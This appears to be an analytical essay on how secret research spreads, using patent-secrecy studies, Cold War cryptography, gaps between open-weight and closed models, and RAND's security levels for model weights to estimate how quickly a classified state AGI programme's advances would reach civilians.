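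Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (published in *Management Science* in 2023), used that mass cancellation to measure how secrecy affects later invention. He found archival records of 8,475 of the secret applications, 6,353 of which had become patents by 1979. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents because most of them stayed secret after 1945.

Gross compared inventions that were secret for a long time with inventions that were secret only briefly. Comparing secret patents with open ones would have been misleading, because officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy. The secret patents were cited by later patents more than one and a half times as often as typical patents of the same class and year. Most secrecy orders ended on the same day, so an application from 1940 had usually been secret for years and one from early 1945 for months. An order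 delayed the patent by about two and a half years for applications filed in 1940, by 1.3 years for those filed in 1942, and by no measurable amount for those filed in 1945.

For each filing year, he took the gap between secret patents and open patents in the same technical class, and then asked how that gap changed:

*effect of shorter secrecy = (secret − open) in 1945 − (secret − open) in 1940*

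Among companies without wartime research contracts from the government, the figure was about 13 percentage points. Relative to open patents of the same year, these companies' secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited at least once later than those from 1940. Applications that officials had reviewed and then left open showed no such pattern, so the review alone doesn't explain it.

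Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the original invention, and the gap faded after that. This suggests that secrecy prevented one generation of follow-on inventions and that other inventors then caught up.

Neither the full sample nor the companies with government research contracts showed a detectable loss. Contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers, which may be why secrecy harmed them less. An AI company working inside a state programme might likewise keep building on its secrets while companies outside the programme could not.

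### Commercial use, and whether the secrets held

The evidence on commercial use comes from one company, Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer of the time and the one with the most secrecy orders. Gross collected 572 chemical word stems that first appeared in wartime patent titles and searched for them in five of its product catalogues. About 10% of the stems from ordinary patents appeared in a typical edition. Almost none of the stems from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. Secrecy seems to have kept these products off the market for a few years. The delay may have done customers less harm than this suggests, since other companies could have sold substitutes.

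The more of a company's wartime patent applications in a field the government had made secret, the less likely the company was to patent in that field after the war, even though the secrecy orders had ended. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and came mostly from small companies and those without a government customer. Gross can't tell for certain whether these companies stopped inventing or only stopped applying for patents. He leans towards the first explanation because large companies are generally the ones that switch between patents and trade secrets, and here the small ones reacted most.

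Gross tested whether secrecy had kept ideas from spreading by tracking 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war, nearly 100 of them from secret patents. He measured how often they appeared in the text of other patents and in the millions of books Google has scanned. Until 1945, words from secret patents spread no faster than the rest. Their use jumped that year and stayed higher through at least 1955. If the ideas had been circulating freely during the war, the jump should have come earlier.

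This test can detect a leaked secret only if someone prints it, so it misses engineers who talked to each other without publishing. A spy who photographed a patent application would not have changed the vocabulary of American books either, so the result is compatible with everything the Soviets took from Los Alamos. Gross shows that civilians at large did not get the ideas until the government released them, which matters a great deal for wide availability but much less for theft by a rival state.

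There are other reasons for caution. Patents listed their citations only from February 1947, so the data miss the earliest follow-on work. The proportion of reviewed applications that officials made secret also rose from about 25% in 1941 to 40% in 1945. Gross finds no clear sign that their standards changed, but if they became less selective, the later secret patents would have been less important on average, and secrecy would have done more harm than he estimates. Finally, the technical fields with the most secrecy orders were growing fast both before and after the war, so the damage to invention as a whole may have been small.

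### Military money and civilian research

Government research can lead companies to spend more of their own money on research, which economists call crowding in. It can also employ so many of the available engineers that companies do less research, an effect called crowding out.

Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) find in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* that a 10% increase in government-funded research in an industry raises privately funded research there by 5 to 6%, an effect called crowding in. Their data cover 26 industries in 26 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, from 1987 to 2009. A second dataset follows about 12,500 French companies.

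The difficulty in such a study is that governments don't hand out money at random. If they help industries that are already thriving, research money will seem to cause growth that would have happened anyway, and if they rescue failing industries, the money will look useless. The study deals with this through an instrument, a variable that changes government funding for reasons unrelated to how well the industry is doing. For each industry and year, Moretti and colleagues calculated

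*predicted defence research = the country's total defence research × the industry's usual share*

Total defence research spending rises and falls with wars, elections and terrorist attacks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, American defence research increased sharply, and aerospace received far more of it than textiles did. Trends in the aerospace industry did not cause the attacks, so if private aerospace research then grows faster than usual, the government's money is a plausible cause. The study based each industry's share on American and French figures from the previous year to keep local conditions from influencing it.

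The method would fail if companies spent more on research because they expected larger orders for aircraft. The economists repeated the analysis with military wages and purchases other than research, and found no such effect on private research. This is reassuring, though they don't claim to have ruled the problem out.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An earlier version of the paper put it at 4.3% for each 10% of extra government money, but the estimate for individual French companies is only about 1.2%. The industry estimate implies that each extra public dollar leads to six dollars of private spending, while the French estimate implies €0.85 for each public euro. Part of the difference may come from research by rival companies, which the industry figures include. Even so, six dollars for one seems implausibly large as a prediction for any particular programme.

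Companies also tend to spend more on research when foreign governments fund more research in their industry. For a 10% increase in foreign government funding, the estimated rise in company spending ranges from 1.5% when the study gives most weight to countries with similar incomes to 9% when it gives most weight to countries with similar patents. One of the study's measures of closeness between countries showed no clear effect. This evidence is weaker because the study used its instrument only for domestic funding.

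Private research abroad, by contrast, either had no effect on research by companies at home or reduced it. To explain the difference, Moretti and colleagues suggest that governments may require the researchers they fund to publish, or may fund more basic work. Neither explanation has been tested. If the first is right, the cross-border benefit depends on openness, and a classified programme would produce much less of that benefit.

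### Places that kept their advantage

State research can also have lasting effects on the places where it happens. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which ran most of America's civilian-staffed war research. The OSRD signed 2,254 contracts with 461 companies and universities, worth more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

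The study divides the country into clusters, each made up of one county and one field of technology, and compares those where OSRD funded a large share of wartime patents with those where it funded a small share. Before 1940, patenting was growing at about the same rate in both groups. Clusters with twice the OSRD share had about 20% more patenting by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where OSRD had its main radar laboratory, patenting in communications rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back, and by 1965 was more than ten times its pre-war level.

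Most of the additional patents did not cite OSRD's patents, and most belonged to companies that had never worked for it. The war work appears to have created concentrations of engineers, suppliers and laboratories that then attracted others. Judging by citations, the technical results seem to have mattered less. Only counties already among the most inventive 5% before the war benefited. Some of their growth probably came from inventors moving in from other places, so the 30% is not a gain for the whole country.

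The Soviet Union's science cities were an even purer version of this experiment. These towns were devoted to research and often closed to outsiders, and officials chose their sites largely for military and strategic reasons. In *The Long-Run Effects of R&D Place-Based Policies*, Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia (2022) compared them with Russian towns that had been similar when the cities were founded. The science cities are more innovative and productive today, with more highly skilled workers, who earn more. Schweiger and colleagues note that this advantage survived massive cuts in state research funding after 1991.

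Even secret research can therefore benefit civilians decades later. But the study compares the cities with other towns, and secret knowledge that had spread across Russia would have helped those towns too. The cities' advantage is more consistent with skills and institutions that stayed there.

### Why studies of open research can't tell us about secret research

The different findings are easier to reconcile if the civilian benefit from state research has two parts. Let *M* be what civilians gain from the money itself, through trained staff, equipment and new suppliers. Let *K* be what they would gain from the results if the state published all of them, and let *s* be the share it keeps secret. Then

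*B = M + (1 − s) × K*

Most studies of defence research cover programmes that are largely open, or mix open and secret work without separating them. They estimate roughly *M + K*, which doesn't show how much of the benefit would survive complete secrecy. For example, a total benefit of 10 could mean that complete secrecy would leave civilians with 8 (if *M* is 8 and *K* is 2) or with only 2 (if *M* is 2 and *K* is 8).

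Moretti and colleagues mention the argument that secrecy limits what civilian companies can gain from military research, but their data can't test it. The data show how much money companies received, but not how much of the work was classified. Their main measure also leaves out research in the government's own laboratories, where some of the most secret work takes place. The companies' additional spending could have come entirely from benefits that don't depend on releasing secret results. For example, a state-funded laboratory can also serve civilian projects, and so can an engineer who learned a technique on a military contract.

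The patent study, which compares inventions hidden for different lengths of time, suggests that *K* was above zero for companies outside the war effort. The study of OSRD suggests that *M* was large. Predicting the effects of a classified AGI project would require measuring both in the same secret programme, which nobody has done.

Even *M* might be small or negative for AI. Crowding in depends on a supply of researchers that can grow or draw from other industries, and Moretti and colleagues point out that if the supply is fixed, public research displaces private research. Aerospace companies could hire engineers from elsewhere in the economy, but a secret AGI project would want the few people who have run the largest training jobs, along with advanced chips that are already scarce. It could take both from civilian companies for years before it trained anyone new. Over twenty years the effect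 might look more like the one in Middlesex County, but dangerous capabilities could arrive much sooner.

### Cryptography: secret research on software

Cryptography is the closest historical case to secret AI research. Its main products are mathematical ideas and programs, which anyone with a computer can copy, and intelligence agencies employed many of its best people. It was one of the most heavily restricted fields during the Second World War. By Gross's count, 45% of the cryptography patent applications from 1939 to 1945 that were later granted had been under secrecy orders, and two of them stayed secret until 2000.

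For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. This was expensive for armies and nearly impossible for strangers who wanted to do business. In January 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, wrote an internal paper arguing that the shared key was unnecessary. The recipient could publish one key for locking messages and keep a different one for unlocking them, a method now called public-key encryption. Ellis had taken the idea from a wartime report by Bell Telephone researchers about hiding speech on a phone line, but he didn't know of a mathematical function that would make it work.

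Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, found a practical method of public-key encryption in 1973, reportedly in a single evening. It relies on two large prime numbers being easy to multiply but hard to recover from their product. In 1974 his colleague Malcolm Williamson worked out a related method that lets two people agree on a secret key over a line that others are listening to. Williamson had doubts about the whole approach and did not write down the simplest version until August 1976.

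GCHQ told its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA), about the work. Neither agency is known to have used it before civilians published the same ideas. The calculations were slow on the computers of the time, and armies already had ways of delivering keys. Banks and online shops, which GCHQ did not serve, needed the invention most.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key encryption, along with a method like Williamson's, in November 1976. Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, had independently devised a slower scheme in 1974. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT described a system, now called RSA, that was essentially the same as Cocks's. By the mid-1990s, web browsers were using it to protect credit card payments. GCHQ acknowledged its own work only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

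### The attack that IBM kept quiet

Differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers, stayed secret for longer. The attacker obtains the encrypted versions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how the outputs differ. In real ciphers, some output differences are more common than chance would predict, and attackers can use this pattern to learn about the key.

IBM researchers found this method by 1974 while designing a cipher that became the US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES). The NSA apparently knew about it already, and the two organisations agreed to keep it secret. IBM adjusted the cipher's internal tables to resist the attack without explaining why. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in 1994 that publishing the design principles would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers, and that the United States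 would have lost an advantage over foreign countries.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the method in Israel and presented it in August 1990. They noticed that DES resisted it unusually well and that small changes to the tables made it much weaker. In 1992 they showed how to break the full cipher with about 2<sup>47</sup> (140 trillion) chosen messages. Their attack needed fewer steps than trying keys one by one, which would take about 2<sup>55</sup> attempts on average, but an attacker would have had to get the target to encrypt all those messages.

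For sixteen years, DES protected its users against an attack that was kept secret from them. Designers of other ciphers did not have the knowledge that had helped make DES resistant. The attack, which Biham and Shamir later published, broke FEAL, a cipher that the Japanese telephone company NTT had published in 1987. By keeping the attack secret, the NSA preserved its ability to read messages encrypted with weaker ciphers, including those of civilians who thought their messages were safe.

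DES also shows that people can study a product for years without discovering the secret behind it. The cipher's tables were public from 1975, and many researchers examined them closely because they suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them. They still took fifteen years to find the real reason the tables had been changed.

The table below lists the main delays. The last row concerns an algorithm that produces short fingerprints of files. The US government published the algorithm in 1993, then corrected it at the NSA's request without saying what was wrong.

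| Idea | Known in secret | Public rediscovery | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public-key encryption is possible | January 1970 | November 1976 | Nearly 7 years |
| A practical system based on prime numbers | November 1973 | April 1977 | About 3½ years |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | 1974 | November 1976 | 2 to 3 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | August 1990 | About 16 years |
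| The flaw in the fingerprint algorithm SHA | By 1994 | August 1998 | About 4 years |

No evidence has emerged that the public discoverers of the first four ideas learned anything from the secret work. With SHA, they learned from the visible correction that there was something to find, much as Soviet readers had from the deletion of a sentence in the Smyth Report. Civilians otherwise made the discoveries themselves, so almost nothing in the table counts as spillover.

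The secrets at GCHQ and IBM seem not to have leaked, so the first four delays in the table show how long outsiders needed to make the same discoveries on their own. The history of the atomic bomb cannot show this, because some of its secrets leaked.

The US government tried to stop the rediscoveries from spreading. In 1978 it issued secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, and on a voice scrambler by a group of inventors in Seattle. Both orders caused public protests, and officials withdrew them within months. Secrecy orders had worked on thousands of inventions in wartime, but they were much harder to use in peacetime against an academic who was willing to go to the press.

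### How well the comparison holds for AI

The delays in the table are probably shorter than those for secret research in general, because we know only about the secrets that came out. Suppose an agency made ten important discoveries in the 1970s, civilians rediscovered four of them after an average of seven years, and the other six are still secret. A historian who knows only about the four would report a typical delay of seven years, when the true median is already around fifty. Nobody outside the agencies knows how many discoveries are still secret.

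Famous cases are also a biased sample of what agencies know. GCHQ had reason to be proud of Ellis and Cocks, and by 1997 publishing their papers did it no harm. An agency would keep secret an attack that still worked against a foreign government's cipher. But agencies don't necessarily hold many secrets that civilians haven't discovered. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published another attack on DES, linear cryptanalysis, which the cipher's tables resist less well. The designers seem not to have anticipated it, so even in this field civilians may have found something important first.

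The number of people looking matters as well. When Ellis wrote his paper, hardly anyone outside the intelligence agencies did serious research in cryptography, and the first of the field's annual CRYPTO conferences did not take place until 1981. NeurIPS, one of several large AI conferences, received more than 20,000 papers in 2025. If each of *n* independent researchers has a chance *h* of finding an idea in a given year, and *h* is small, the average wait is roughly

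*1 / (n × h)*

Ten times as many researchers would shorten the wait by less than a factor of ten, because researchers read the same papers and tend to try the same things. Civilians took only about four years to find the SHA flaw, when the field was much larger than in 1974. But this is one case, and the correction had given them a hint.

Delays in AI should also be short because a state AGI programme would start with methods that companies had developed, whereas GCHQ and the NSA started far ahead of the public. The programme's early discoveries would therefore be ones that civilian researchers were close to making themselves. Delays would be longer if the programme hired many of those researchers, or if the government restricted publication in the whole field, since both would reduce *n*.

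The cost of AI experiments, however, makes independent rediscovery less likely. Merkle could work on his scheme as a student, and Cocks could test his idea with pencil and paper. Many AI methods can be shown to work only in very large training runs, so a university group might think of the right idea and never find out that it works. For such ideas, the relevant *n* is the number of organisations that can afford the experiment, which might be five or ten, and could be smaller if the state bought up enough chips.

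Rediscovering a secret method is also less useful in AI than in cryptography. Once Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had published a few pages on their encryption method, any competent programmer could write a working version. Someone who rediscovers an AI training method still needs data, chips and people who know how to do the training.

I would rely more on the cryptographic cases than on the patents to judge when civilians reach a secret idea, and more on the patents to judge what happens to everyone who doesn't reach it.

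## How fast AI research would spread once a state held it

Secrets about the atomic bomb and cryptography took between two months and sixteen years to reach outsiders, a range too wide to help much with forecasting. The figures for commercial AI are narrower, because several groups measure how long it takes for a model that anyone can download to match the best ones on sale. This delay is the closest thing to a measured speed of spread in AI, although it is a poor guide to a classified programme.

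### How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones

Developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access over the internet. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model so far and found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. Epoch tested significance by resampling its benchmark data many times and recalculating the scores. It counted the open model as having caught up if that model scored higher than the leading model in at least 5% of the recalculations.

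Epoch's test is generous because an open model can count as matching a closed one even if its central score is lower. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, but the error ranges of the two scores overlap heavily. When Epoch required the open model's central score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

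Epoch also warns that its figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on benchmarks with private questions, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Companies also hold back some of their best models, and Epoch can't score models with too few public results.

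The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests a more dangerous ability, hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (AISI, July 2026) covers two Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI first gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months before it.

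AISI then tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months before it, and that model wasn't at the frontier of cyber ability even when it came out. On this test, V4-Pro therefore lagged by more than AISI's headline range of four to seven months. The network had no active defenders, and AISI treats the result as weaker evidence than the short tasks.

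| What the testers compared | Period | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Cyber ability (AISI) | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Cyber ability (AISI) | Two models from 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* more recently put the gap in cyber capability at six to seven months as of October 2026, with Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. This figure comes from a different set of tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened since July.

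An average lag can also hide a large gap between the most capable models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

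### Why a secret programme would not follow the same schedule

The open-weight lag starts when a company puts a model on sale, so it measures the time from civilian release to wide availability. Nobody has data for AI on the earlier interval that matters with a state programme, between the state first achieving a capability and civilians getting it.

Companies also help others catch up by selling access to their models, losing staff to rivals and launching products that show what has become possible. A state programme might instead run its models on an isolated network for a few hundred officials, forbid its researchers to join competitors, and announce nothing. If it did all of this, others would take far longer than four months to catch up.

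But the interval could also be very short if civilian companies were working on the same problems with as many chips as the state. They might even reach the capability first, without any spillover.

### Knowing that something works

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasoned before it answered and so did much better on hard problems. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that worked in a similar way, in January 2025. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing* compares the two on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, and describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model, although it had not fully caught up. By the same comparison, open-weight models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4.

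One reason for the speed was that users of o1-preview could see roughly what OpenAI had done. The model took longer to answer, and the extra time improved its answers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, gives reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer. A subtle training trick, by contrast, may not show in a model's behaviour.

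A state could reveal much less. If an agency used a secret model to break into foreign networks, the victims might work out that someone had become very good at finding software flaws. They would not learn whether the cause was a new training method, a larger model or a bigger team of hackers. The attacks would then be weak evidence that such a model could be built, and a company might hesitate to spend a billion dollars trying to build one.

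DeepSeek also had everything else it needed. It had finished its own large model, V3, in December 2024, and had the chips and staff to train it further. A company without a strong starting model would have needed much longer than four months, even if it could see the same product.

### Distillation

People dispute whether DeepSeek also distilled o1 by training R1 on o1's answers. A developer can use distillation to reproduce an ability without discovering how the original makers produced it, but needs a reasonably good starting model, enough chips to train it further, and a great many answers from the original model.

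OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek used o1 in this way to build R1, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen* (2025). The complaints have since broadened, and the House committees' accusations about proxy networks and fake accounts cover major Chinese developers in general. The American companies compete with the firms they accuse, and outsiders can't easily check their claims, because two models can give similar answers for innocent reasons, such as training on the same web pages.

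Distillation could also help explain why a copied model does well on ordinary tasks and badly on the hardest ones. The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives it as a possible reason for the results of Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 real vulnerabilities in the engine that runs web page code in Chrome. It did better than earlier open-weight models but could not complete the most difficult stages of an attack. A shortage of chips or specialised training data would explain this just as well.

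Distillation requires a model's outputs, so a state that kept its model on an isolated network would prevent almost everyone from distilling it. An insider could still smuggle answers out. If 300 officials each asked the model 50 questions a day, they would get about 3.75 million answers in 250 working days, and 1% of those would be 37,500. That might be enough to teach another model a narrow skill, but probably not to reproduce the original's general ability.

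If the state connected its model to the internet, it would lose much of this protection. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on securing model weights, told AI Frontiers that nobody knows how to put an AI system online and be sure that attackers can't extract sensitive information from it. Researchers have already recovered parts of one OpenAI model just by querying it.

### Algorithmic insights

The best-known case for guarding insights more closely than hardware is Situational Awareness, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in 2024. He estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a factor of three. A lead of *L* years in algorithms is then worth the same as

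*10<sup>0.5 × L</sup>*

times as much computing power. A two-year lead is worth a cluster ten times as large, and a four-year lead one a hundred times as large. By his reckoning, American export controls make computing about three times as expensive for Chinese laboratories, so a single year's worth of leaked algorithms would cancel them out.

Aschenbrenner thought such leaks were easy. He described laboratories where thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with hardly any background checks, and where researchers talked at parties. He predicted that American companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. According to the indictment, the Google engineer charged in 2024 avoided immediate detection by pasting code into a notes application and saving it as PDFs.

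He also thought the secrets were defensible, because perhaps only dozens of people really need to know how a given breakthrough works. A simple calculation supports him. If each of *N* people who know a secret has an independent chance *q* of giving it away in a year, the chance that it survives the year is

*(1 − q)<sup>N</sup>*

With *q* at 0.1%, a secret that 1,000 people know has a 37% chance of staying secret for a year, and one that 50 people know has a 95% chance. A state can reduce *N* more easily than a company can, because it can punish people who share what they shouldn't. But research suffers when people can't combine ideas from different teams. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out this problem at their highest level of protection.

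More than two years later, it is hard to say whether Aschenbrenner's prediction came true. He expected open-weight models to fall far behind if companies kept their secrets, but on Epoch's index the lag has stayed at three to four months. Leaks would explain this, but so would distillation, independent discovery, or DeepSeek's published paper on how it trained R1, and the lag alone doesn't show which were responsible.

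Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a leaked method, like a rediscovered one, is of little use without computing power, data and engineering talent. If a company has a tenth as many chips as a state programme, and its algorithms are a third as efficient, it has a thirtieth of the programme's effective compute. Even if all the programme's algorithms leaked, the company's share would rise only to a tenth, because it would still have a tenth as many chips.

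A leaked method for training large models from scratch would probably help only a handful of companies at first, because few civilian organisations have the necessary hardware. DeepSeek is the usual counterexample, because it competed with leading American models on several benchmarks using about a tenth of the computing power. It reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of V3, but that figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, and analysts have put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

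A model can be improved after its main training by methods such as further training on small sets of examples, better prompting, and software that lets it use tools. These methods are cheap, and a small team could apply them to an open-weight model that someone else had already paid to train. If a state discovered such a method that made models much better at designing pathogens, a leak could put it within reach of thousands of people in weeks, and the chip shortage would do very little to prevent this.

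The value of an insight has little to do with how easy it is to guard. Participants in RAND's workshop on the subject thought that some of the most important ideas in AI could leak through one overheard phone call.

### Model weights

Weights can spread faster than anything else a programme holds, but they may also not spread at all. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists only two other things a thief needs to use stolen weights: computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. A two-terabyte model would fill the memory of roughly a dozen top-end AI chips, which many companies and universities could afford. The thief doesn't need the original training data and could manage with a few competent engineers.

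RAND defines five security levels by the attackers that each should usually stop:

| Level | Attackers |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more skilled groups |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | The ordinary operations of leading state intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states |

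Each level adds to the measures of the one below it. At SL3, staff can work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave the system. At SL5, the weights sit on a completely isolated network except when the model is in use, behind eight independent layers of security.

A limit on outgoing data can protect a model's weights well because the file is so large, but a programme could still lose the ideas behind them. A two-terabyte file would take 23 days to copy at one megabyte per second and more than six years at ten kilobytes per second. Even at the slower rate, a one-page description of an algorithm would get out in under a second.

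In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. Some of the experts it interviewed thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's priority operation.

The outlook has not improved much since. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes an industry effort to reach SL5 and warns that, on the current path, companies will probably automate much of AI research before they reach it. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. It also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which outsiders were able to use Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. This is much less serious than taking the model's weights. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security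 Level 5*, proposes a national programme to develop the missing defences.

A state programme would have some protections that companies lack, including guarded sites, vetted staff and advice from its own intelligence agencies. It might reach SL4, which should keep out criminals and leave only a few foreign governments able to steal the weights. Those governments would have good reason to keep a stolen model secret, so civilians might get nothing for years, unless the thieving government's own security failed or it published the weights to hurt its rival.

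### Engineering skill

People who know how to run large training jobs take that skill with them when they move, so a state can slow its spread by making it hard for them to leave. Anyone who wants the skill has to hire several of these people, because each knows only part of the work, and then give them a cluster large enough to practise on. Aschenbrenner heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, tried to recruit nearly everyone named on a Google paper about the Gemini models. This is hearsay, but one would expect it from a company that valued the skill more than the published results.

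A state programme would also leave out many skilled researchers. By one count, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers are originally from China, and AI Frontiers notes that an American project might be unable to get security clearances for many of the people it wanted. Others would refuse to live under its restrictions. These researchers would keep working for civilian companies and be well placed to use whatever leaked.

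The estimates in the table are guesses informed by the wartime leaks and the commercial lags. They assume a programme that is better guarded than today's companies but short of SL5.

| What spreads | Time until a civilian has it | What the civilian still needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existence proof | Days after a visible use; indefinite if the use stays hidden | A method, data, chips and staff, then four months to two years of work |
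| Algorithmic insight | A few months to two years | Engineers and data; many chips for a training method, few for a prompting trick |
| Model weights | Hours after a successful theft by civilians; possibly never | Chips to run the model and a few engineers |
| Engineering skill | One to five years, as staff leave | An employer with a large cluster and other experienced people |

### When AI does the research

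All of these estimates assume that people do most of the research. If AI systems did it, a secret programme could get much further ahead before anyone noticed. Suppose AI makes the programme's research *m* times as fast while outsiders continue at the normal pace. After *T* months its lead has grown by

*(m − 1) × T*

months of normal progress. With *m* at 3, one year of secret work adds a two-year lead. The programme would hire few new people and need not release anything, so outsiders would lose two of their usual clues. Its data centres and electricity use would still be visible, but these don't reveal what the chips are doing.

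Secrets might also last longer, because fewer people would know them. If 50 researchers supervised AI systems that did the work of 1,000, the chance of a leak by staff would fall sharply. But the AI systems would also have access to the secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend controlling the use of secret insights as training data even at their second level of protection. At the fourth, they would ban AI coding assistants that run on outside computers.

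A programme's most damaging loss would be the weights of an automated researcher, because the thief would gain its research skill and possibly the programme's methods. Aschenbrenner worries most that China would steal such a model just as AI begins to speed up its own development, and use it to erase any American lead. Computing power would limit the gains from such a theft too. A thief with a tenth of the chips could run about a tenth as many copies, and those copies would compete with each other for chips to run experiments.

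Automation would also help outsiders if they had it. At triple the normal pace, they would cover a lead worth 24 months of normal progress in eight months. They would also rediscover secret ideas sooner, since thousands of automated researchers could work through possibilities that people had no time to test. The gain would be less than proportional to the number of automated researchers, because copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas.

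How long a secret lasted would depend mostly on what the state had left in civilian hands. If companies kept automated researchers of similar quality and enough chips to run them, they might rediscover most results within months. If the state had taken over the best models and bought up the chips, its lead could grow for years, until someone stole the model weights.

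## Whether spillover would bring dangerous capabilities sooner

How much time a leaked method would save civilians depends on how fast they were already moving, and simple arithmetic gives a rough answer.

### The time that one insight saves

Suppose that civilian computing power grows *g*-fold each year and that the efficiency of civilian algorithms grows *r*-fold. Effective compute is the product of the two, so it grows by *g × r*. If a capability needs *D* times the effective compute that civilians have now, they will reach it in

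*ln D / (ln g + ln r)*

years. An insight that makes training *k* times as efficient cuts the shortfall from *D* to *D/k*, which saves

*ln k / (ln g + ln r)*

years. The saving doesn't depend on *D*, so the insight is worth the same amount of time whether the capability is two years away or ten. (It can't save more time than was left, of course.)

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts *g*, the yearly growth since 2020 in the computing power used to train frontier language models, at a factor of five, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same rate. Company spending offers a rough check. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on computing grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Each dollar also buys about 49% more chip performance every year, so the two companies' computing power should be growing 4.5 to 6-fold a year.

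For *r*, a much-cited 2024 study found a factor of three. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists it with later estimates, and also credits the first reasoning models with a gain of roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics benchmarks. A secret insight as large as that one would have a *k* of 10 and would save

*ln 10 / (ln 5 + ln 3) = 2.30 / 2.71 ≈ 0.85 years*

or about ten months. This is an illustration. Researchers have measured *g* and *r*, if roughly, but nobody knows what a state's secrets would be worth.

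Estimates of *r* vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three of roughly three or four. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale and separates the effect of computing power from everything else. Within three families of Llama models, capability rose by 0.168 points on average for each unit of ln(computing power). Frontier models improved by 0.297 points a year beyond what extra computing power explained. Reaching a given level therefore took *e*<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six, times less computing power each year. The three Llama families give very different answers, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

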